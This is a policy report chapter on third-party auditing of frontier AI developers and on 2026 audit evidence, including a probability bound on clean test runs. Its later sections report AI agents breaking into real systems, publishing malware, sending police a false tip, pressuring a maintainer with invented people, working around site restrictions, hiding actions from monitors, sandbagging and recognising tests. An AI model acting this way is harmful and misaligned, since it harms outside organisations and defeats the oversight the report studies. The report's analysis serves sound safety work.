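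## Third-party audits and the licensing of auditors

An audit starts with asking a developer for the dated records behind its claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain how outside experts could verify developers' safety claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. Several of them work for organisations that would do this auditing, such as METR and Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers. They stand to gain if auditing spreads, but they also have more experience of it than almost anyone else.

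### What an auditor does

An audit of Heron, the invented model from earlier, would start with a contract that settles the questions the audit will answer, the auditor's access and its right to publish. Before running any tests, the auditor would write down what they are and which results would count as a failure, so that it could not change the criteria afterwards. It would then test Heron with the safeguards on, to see what customers can get from the model, and with them off, to see what would happen if the safeguards failed.

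Other members of the team would compare Northlake's documents with its records. They would repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read the log of the decision to release Heron and interview the people who made it. They would also confirm that the version they tested was the one customers use. Northlake would see a draft and could correct factual errors, and the auditor would keep the company's objections on file. In the final report, the auditor would describe what it examined, how confident it was and what it had asked for but not received. Brundage and colleagues think an auditor should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as auditors do in other fields.

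Auditors do much of their work by reading documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Other audits require access to the models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

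An auditor can check whether a developer complied with its safety framework or whether the framework is adequate. Suppose Northlake's framework allows the release of a model if fewer than 5% of jailbreak attempts succeed. A compliance auditor would check that Northlake ran the test properly, that 1% of attempts on its model Heron succeeded, and that the right manager approved the release. Northlake would pass this audit even if it had set the limit at 50%. An auditor judging adequacy would ask whether 5% is low enough for a model that can write attack code, and whether the framework ignores other dangers.

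An auditor can check compliance using only the company's rules and records, but judging adequacy also requires an outside standard of acceptable risk. Brundage and colleagues say that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist yet. A licensing authority needs a judgement of adequacy to decide whether to grant permission. Compliance audits become more useful to it after permission is granted, when auditors can check whether the company is meeting the conditions.

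### Four levels of assurance

How far an authority can rely on an audit depends on what the auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to make this explicit.

| Level | Typical work | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks of testing one system through its programming interface, with a few internal documents | Dangerous skills that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Skills that are harder to bring out; anything the company conceals |
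| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with internal records, staff interviews and all safeguards removable | Careless practices; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Years of access to all models and major decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
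| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification, with hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception by a company with large resources | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In Heron's case, an AAL-1 audit would have been enough to discover that jailbreaks worked in 30 of 200 attempts. It would not have revealed that Northlake's staff were leaving a jailbreak out of the incident reports. An AAL-2 audit might have missed the omission too, if the auditor had sampled other records.

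Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels possibly several million dollars a year. They stress that these are loose estimates. Even the highest figures would be well under 1% of what the largest developers spend on AI, so money is not the main obstacle. In January 2026 they thought that only AAL-1 was achievable immediately and that AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-year. AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if developers and others invested quickly in the necessary technology. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

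An accurate audit can also mislead if the auditor examined the wrong thing. A company may protect its public model well but give a business partner a version with weaker filters. It may secure its API but store the model's weights where a thief could copy them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, and they want each finding to expire when the conditions it was based on change.

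### How much access an auditor needs

Developers resist giving auditors deep access to their models because it can expose trade secrets and private data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested which audits need such access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied each probe's depth of access to a model, amount of data and size.

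One task was to estimate how differently a simple model treated two groups of people. More queries helped most, because the model's answers already contain this information. With a reasonably large probe, the extra queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while seeing inside the model cut it by at most 0.03.

Access mattered much more for catching a dishonest developer. In this task, the developer sometimes passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, no matter how much data it had. With full access to the model's internal calculations, the average score rose to about 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

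The probes were also tested on lies told by four language models. A probe trained on 100 transcripts with access to one layer of a model's internal calculations scored 0.92 on average, slightly better than a probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without that access. Access to deeper layers added little for most of the models. But these probes were tested on the same kind of lie they had been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar kinds of lies to 0.67 on new kinds, and more training data sometimes lowered the score on the new kinds.

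The models in the first two tasks were tiny, and a probe cannot read emails or interview staff, so these results do not settle how much access a regulator should demand for a frontier model. They do suggest that the regulator should first decide what it wants to know. Measuring how often jailbreaks work on Heron requires many attempts but little inside access, whereas an auditor that suspects Northlake of supplying false answers needs access to more than those answers.

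A developer can restrict even the investigation of a serious incident. In 2026 autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had six days and seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* adds that OpenAI and the researchers originally planned two days. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits, after they pointed out gaps in the data.

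### The FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors

The FRONTIER Act, the US House of Representatives bill, would make access a legal right and require both kinds of audit. The outside auditor that checks a large developer's compliance each year would need relevant expertise but no licence. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to give the auditor access to the necessary records, staff and systems, though it could forbid copying or require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises.

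The independent verification organisations that judge very large developers would need a licence from the Commerce Department. An applicant would send the department a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it would keep up with the technology. The department could grant the licence only if it found that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Developers would have up to a year to hire an auditor after the department licensed the first one with room for a client, so the duty would never begin if no applicant qualified.

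The auditor would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. It would send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. If a report arrived on 1 March, the developer would have until 15 March to tell the auditor how it planned to correct any problems. The auditor would have seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan was good enough. By 31 March the developer would have to send that opinion to the department and publish the report with any redactions. The department could review redactions that it or a participating state attorney general thought too broad.

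A faster procedure applies when the auditor concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The auditor must then refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can consider an emergency order. The 72 hours start when the auditor reaches its conclusion, not when it finds the first evidence, so a hesitant auditor could take much longer to refer the matter without breaking the rule.

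The bill would protect licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. The one exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. A company that lost $1 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the auditor even for wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, because a small nonprofit could not risk a claim for billions of dollars. But it leaves the loss of the licence as the main penalty for bad work. The department would have to revoke a licence if it found that:

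- the auditor's plan was materially misleading, or the auditor had departed from it in a way that seriously impaired its work;
- a change had compromised the auditor's independence from the AI industry;
- its methods had become obsolete;
- it had failed in its other duties under the bill;
- a model it had verified lacked acceptable protection against catastrophic risk.

An auditor of an unsafe model could keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer was to blame for not making the fix. This gives auditors a strong reason to search carefully, but also a reason to list every conceivable weakness, since they could lose their licence over a problem they left out. The department might then receive very long reports in which the serious problems were hard to find.

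### Ball's alternative: protection for developers

Ball's 2025 proposal for private governance would protect a developer from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models if it obtained a voluntary certificate from a government-authorised private body. Developers could still release models without the certificate, so it would not be a permission to operate.

The proposal would give developers a financial reason to accept outside scrutiny, and private bodies could probably update technical standards faster than Congress could. But the value of protection from lawsuits depends on how often courts would otherwise hold developers liable for misuse of their models. If courts would normally blame the criminal, a developer would gain little by joining. If they would often blame the developer, certification would leave some victims without compensation and give the developer less reason to do more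 than the standard required.

Certifiers that compete for clients might do so by being lenient, so the government would have to be willing to withdraw a lenient certifier's authority. If certification protects developers from legal claims, a legislature could make the arrangement safer by limiting that protection to claims about dangers the certifier had actually examined.

### The arrangements already agreed

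An Illinois law requires annual outside audits from 2028. A developer covered by the law will not be able to stop the audits after a bad report, which was possible under the voluntary arrangements that developers accepted in 2026.

The White House and several leading developers released the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in September 2026. It appears to be the same document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies cite when they announce audits. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the companies promised to adopt robust internal controls, give a team the power to implement them, and have an external auditor evaluate both. An independent committee of each company's board will review the auditor's reports.

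Each company chooses its own auditor, and the auditor needs no licence. Cato likes this flexibility, but points out that the accord does not settle who decides whether controls are "robust" or what happens to a company that breaks its promises. Reuters found that the accord also left open how the reviews should work, so payment, redaction and publication depend on each contract.

Anthropic has gone further with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can remove limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. METR may describe what Anthropic removed and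 say whether it agrees. METR has traditionally relied on donations instead of fees from developers.

METR is so far the only evaluator with these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish freely. Anthropic compared METR's position to that of government inspectors who work permanently inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors.

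OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four assessors. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months and investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. Its role is therefore partly consultancy, which Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep strictly separate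 from audits.

Apollo's terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI limits access to agreed claims, models and periods, and selects the employees Apollo may consult, though Apollo can suggest others. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the rules on publication. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee revealed that colleagues had hidden an incident, as Northlake's staff did, OpenAI could refuse to confirm it. Apollo could then publish the fact that OpenAI refused, but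 would need other evidence to publish the employee's account.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Von Arx's criticism is fair given Altman's promise, but the assessors will still have far more time than the investigators of the Hugging Face incident had.

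| Arrangement | Who pays or provides resources | Who can redact | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, licensed auditors | The developer hires the auditor | The developer, subject to government review | The developer; the auditor also reports directly to the government |
| Joint Commitment | The developer hires the auditor | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract; a board committee reviews the reports |
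| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic provides hardware, offices and access | Anthropic, in narrow categories | METR |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI provides access, tools and computing power | OpenAI, for confidential information | The assessors |

### Who controls the auditor

These terms followed a dispute over publication. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" within days. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have changed in its talks with some evaluators.

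Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full reports and only redacted confidential information. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter demanding independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

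Companies reasonably worry that an evaluator could pass their secrets to a rival. But the details of how a company trained its model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence that the model is dangerous. An authority that grants permissions can avoid much of this conflict by reading the unredacted report itself, as the Commerce Department could under the FRONTIER Act. The public would still have to rely on the auditor's account of what was redacted.

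Developers can influence an audit report without controlling its text or threatening the auditors, because auditors know that future access depends on developers' goodwill. METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face incident, edited their report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that the company's redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

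A developer can also go without a particular reviewer. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Older industries have had similar trouble with inspectors whom companies choose and pay, as with the PIP breast implants.

The usual reply is that only insiders see enough to judge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says inside access is meant to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Von Arx similarly says that employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have overlooked. The evidence supports this. The Hugging Face investigators got fuller transcripts only because they were close enough to the data to notice what was missing, and probes that used only a model's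 answers could not detect a dishonest developer. An evaluator with no ties to the company and no access to its records would be independent but could say little about it.

Auditors can have inside access, however, without the developer choosing them. A licensing authority could appoint the auditor, charge the developer for the cost and make access a condition of the permission. It could also have a different team repeat a sample of the tests, since auditors who spend years among a company's staff may come to share their assumptions. The FRONTIER Act would fine very large developers up to $1 million a day for denying access, but it would let them choose among licensed auditors. Brundage and colleagues require that someone other than the audited company pay for an AAL-3 audit. The bill's audits would not meet that requirement unless the Commerce Department found another way to fund them.

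The shortage of qualified people would be harder to solve, because many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies they would have to audit, or worked for them recently. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly, but would let recent employees do narrow technical work under supervision. Stricter rules would make auditors more independent, but might leave too few of them to examine every large developer twice a year.

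## What the available audit evidence shows about current models

The public evidence on models released in 2026 includes tests of dangerous capabilities, safeguards and behaviour, as well as security reviews and outside reviews of developers' risk reports. A regulator could learn a good deal from it about what the models can do, but much less about how often they will do something they shouldn't. During 2026, several models broke into real computer systems while developers or officials were testing them.

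### What the models can do

Capability tests are the firmest evidence, because one success is enough to show that a model has a skill. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a week after the Chinese developer Moonshot released it and just before its weights were due to be published. In one of the tests, ExploitBench, a model has to turn each of 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. CAISI (2026) scored Kimi K3 at 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at such work in June. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

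The other test was to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17 and the strongest American models got to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, so CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it a way in. The model can clearly do this, but how reliably is unknown, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%.

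CAISI called these results preliminary because the way Kimi K3 was hosted let the testers run only some of their tests. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it was easier to attack than a real one. But the testers also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (fragments of words), and an attacker with more money could let the model continue. The testers had to switch off the American models' safeguards to measure their full skill, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

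CAISI estimated in April that another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the frontier on tests in five subjects. If open-weight models stay about that far behind, a regulator that restricts a skill in a hosted model has less than a year before anyone can download a model with the same skill. Both evaluations used American models only for comparison. A licensing authority would need equally detailed results from CAISI's pre-release tests of those models.

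### Safeguards, security and risk reports

Outsiders have published less about safeguards. (The tests of Claude Fable 5's safeguards became part of the dispute over its suspension in June.) The most revealing review covers the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI's offices between 21 July and 11 August, where they could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get around its restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions.

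OpenAI told the two researchers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they have not verified this. The public has only a broad summary of their 61-page report, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They also assessed the system as it stood on 21 July or earlier, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. A regulator could conclude from this that OpenAI's monitoring had serious gaps in July, but not that OpenAI has closed them. The same researchers could check the fixes in a few days.

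Developers' own accounts of such tests can mislead unintentionally. In April, Anthropic corrected its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview three days after publishing it. The corrected version, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), clarifies that the company's simulated attacks had covered one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system.

Outside reviews of risk reports go back to October 2025, when Anthropic published a review by METR alongside *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In that report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Someone reviewing a risk report can find a flaw in the developer's argument, as METR later did with Anthropic's argument about automated research, but needs separate tests to learn how the model behaves.

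### How the models behave

Between February and July 2026, Apollo Research tested four OpenAI models, mostly in final or near-final versions, for scheming, or secretly working against their developers. Apollo's *Scheming research* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex got near-perfect scores on tasks that measured its ability to sabotage AI research, better than the human baselines. In tests of whether models are inclined to scheme, GPT-5.4 rarely deceived, sabotaged or deliberately underperformed. Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk than the models it compared them with.

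The verdicts on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are relative. As late as December 2025, Apollo judged in absolute terms that GPT-5.2 was unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming. With relative verdicts, small increases in risk could add up over successive releases without any single comparison looking bad.

In early 2026, METR studied internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence by what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected a more robust deployment to become substantially harder to rule out within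 months.

That is a serious finding, though METR acknowledged weaknesses in the exercise. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have withdrawn without the public learning of it. METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusion, and it tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies. The study is therefore good evidence that the industry needs better internal controls, but a regulator deciding about one company would need METR's private report on that company, which the public cannot read.

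Developers also publish their own behaviour tests. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic described agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person to act for them. It had already reported substantial progress on its older tests, in which models resorted to blackmail. Anthropic offered the new cases as examples for other researchers to measure, and regulators should not treat them as estimates of how often such behaviour occurs in normal use.

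### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%, because any higher failure rate would produce *n* trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. That value is *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is close to 3/*n* for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

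After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean 100,000 failures on a service that handles 100 million similar requests. The rate might also be zero, and testers cannot tell which from these trials. To lower the upper limit to 100 failures in 100 million requests, they would need three million trials without a failure. That is feasible for short questions with automatic marking, but the cybersecurity exercises in which Anthropic's models got into trouble took 10 to 34 hours per run.

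Tests of agents are therefore usually small. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of these runs. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs, but that is only about nine runs per model, and a model with no failures in nine runs could still have a failure rate as high as 28%.

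Those runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the code-sharing site, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Results can also lack independence when testers put the same question to a model in 3,000 slightly different ways. The testers may learn little more from the 3,000 answers than they would from a few dozen.

An attacker can make the bound irrelevant by searching for failures. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a safeguard. Testers who try 3,000 prompts at random have a 0.3% chance of finding one. An attacker who automates three million attempts has a 95% chance, and can then reuse the successful prompt or publish it. If that prompt works half the time, the safeguard fails half the time for everyone who copies it, however rare such prompts are. When assessing misuse risk, a regulator should therefore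 give more weight to a test in which skilled people spent a known amount of time trying to break the safeguards than to a long clean record on ordinary prompts.

### Models that recognise tests

The bound also holds only if a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. This was already in doubt in September 2025, when OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported results from a training method developed with Apollo. The method cut covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have distorted these results. Some of the decline could have come from models behaving well because they recognised a test.

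The same month, Apollo found strong signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized tests, and evidence that it deliberately underperformed. In May 2026 Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test recognition it had seen. A study that Apollo published in July suggests one reason to worry. It found that developers' training of their production models makes those models more inclined to seek whatever they believe the grader rewards. That inclination would help a model score well and also make it behave better when tested.

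If a model recognises 90% of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, only 300 of 3,000 clean trials are informative about real use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test, clean trials give no bound, however many there are. Nobody can make this correction precisely, because researchers often detect recognition from a model's written reasoning and, as Anthropic notes, models do not always write down everything that affects their behaviour.

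### Models that entered real systems

In 2026 models also made the opposite mistake and treated the real internet as a test. In September Anthropic published its analysis of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. All four happened during "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model has to steal secret information from a fictional target. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

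| Model | Date | What it did | When the tester found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | January | Broke into an outside machine and viewed one person's data | August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April or later | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and copied and deleted data | 24 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed | 24 July |
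| Anthropic research model | April or later | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | 24 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by AISI | 25–28 July | 19 unsanctioned actions, mostly by Mythos 5 | 28 July |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 July | Sent the police a false tip about a murder | 28 September |

Anthropic began looking for incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations only after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, a break-in at Hugging Face that had begun with a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within a day or two. The two victims it had reached had not noticed anything.

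The review used AI agents to search the records, but they missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs, which contained the January incident, in August while assembling files for METR, before the outside audit began. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records and used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious.

SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the January incident began when Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its target, which made the exercise impossible to finish. The model tried eight times to leave the exercise, but had no way to do so and began looking for other targets. A way to leave might have prevented the break-in.

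#### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July Anthropic thought the first three incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures. The models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and they seemed to Anthropic to believe it. In September the company said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model had written.

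Its main evidence concerned Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run without the earlier context, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real only three times, about 1% of the total. Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after deciding to publish the malicious software, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the software, it almost never did. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise.

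Anthropic then reran the model from chosen points with altered evidence. Just before the model committed to the plan, stronger signs of a real network increased how often it wrote that the target might be real, from about 11% of runs to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of runs with either the weaker or the stronger signs. It abandoned its original route only when the evidence included an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

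An instruction to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model from attacking others 90% of the time when the model had just received it, but only 40% of the time after three more turns. For agents that work for hours, a regulator should therefore require a barrier outside the model, such as a network that blocks connections to anything beyond the exercise, and not accept an instruction as the main safeguard.

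In July, Anthropic had also found it reassuring that the research model stopped after recognising that its target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from the same record, it kept attacking in most cases. The original result was mostly luck, which is a strong reason not to judge a model from a single run.

In these experiments, Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders and could not check all their decisions by hand, and the edited records did not perfectly reproduce the original exercises. The comparison between the model's judgements in and out of context is more reliable than any single percentage, because grader errors would probably affect both sides of the comparison.

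#### What earlier tests had missed

Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never run a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted area. When it built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time.

The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved this way roughly 30% of the time in the rebuilt tests. Each time, they first wrote, correctly, that they were in a simulation. The 30% figure could therefore overstate the danger if the models would have stopped on a real network, or understate it if they would have wrongly concluded that a real network was a simulation too. Test recognition makes a model look safer in some tests and more dangerous in others, so a regulator can't correct for it just by adding a margin.

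Anthropic also checked whether its current defences would have caught the incidents. Its live monitors caught them reliably, and the classifiers that ship with Fable 5 would have blocked the three main ones. But a new monitor that reads models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. The successes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Anthropic already knew what these attacks involved.

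#### The British tests

AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off to find out what a capable attacker could do with them. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

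AISI had no system for watching the exercise as it ran. It noticed the activity three days after it began, when its general security monitoring picked up traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It stopped the tests within an hour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) records that AISI reported the incident publicly on 4 August, a week after finding it. AISI had misconfigured some of the prompts, so the agent wrongly concluded that it could not solve the task within the rules. In other runs the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed.

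AISI warned that it had seen only a few events, under unusual conditions, and could not estimate how likely they were elsewhere. A regulator that had read only Apollo's result on GPT-5.6 Sol from earlier that month would not have expected these events. The two findings do not conflict, however, because Apollo had looked for scheming, and the agents at AISI were apparently just trying too hard to finish their task.

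#### Real websites

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a longer list of less serious cases, in which Claude models had misused ordinary websites. Anthropic described most of them as "persistence", meaning the model works around a restriction instead of stopping, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives several examples. Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool and exploited a flaw in the server to finish its calculations. Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. Mythos 5 obtained public data without paying the usual fee, once in a test and once while an Anthropic researcher was using it for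 work.

The false murder tip came from an exercise in which Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on random web pages and carried them out. Its instructions did not forbid submitting forms. The police website marked the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it. Anthropic found the submission after 72 days and told the police nine days later, according to the dates in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic considered the real-world effects of all these cases minimal, but it switched off live internet access for its internal tests until it could show that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

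#### OpenAI's incidents

The public knows less about OpenAI's cases. In September the company apologised after one of its agents hacked an Australian health data portal, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). California has since sued OpenAI. In the lawsuit, the state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. No outside evaluator has confirmed the number.

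The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was short and narrow. The investigators also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' findings were often incomplete, wrong or overconfident. Anthropic's first search for incidents had failed for a similar reason. Auditors will probably have to use AI to read millions of records, so they should also check by hand a random sample of the records that the AI did not flag.

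The law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's S.B. 53 requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. After Anthropic's October disclosures, federal officials declared that companies must report and repair such incidents. An authority that wants to learn about future incidents would do better to make reporting a condition of each permission, and to extend that condition to incidents during tests and internal use.

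### What outsiders have not examined

Apollo's list of assessments up to July 2026 contains no model from Google or xAI. Its last entry for Anthropic is Claude Opus 4.6 in February, for which Apollo declined to give any formal assessment. METR's study of internal agents covered four American companies, and the CAISI tests of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. None of the three organizations published a test of how much a 2026 model helps with biological weapons.

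Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments rest on public information and public products, and that readers rarely have enough detail to tell whether a developer softened or withheld bad results. They also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. METR's study describes models from February and March, and METR planned to repeat it only late in the year.

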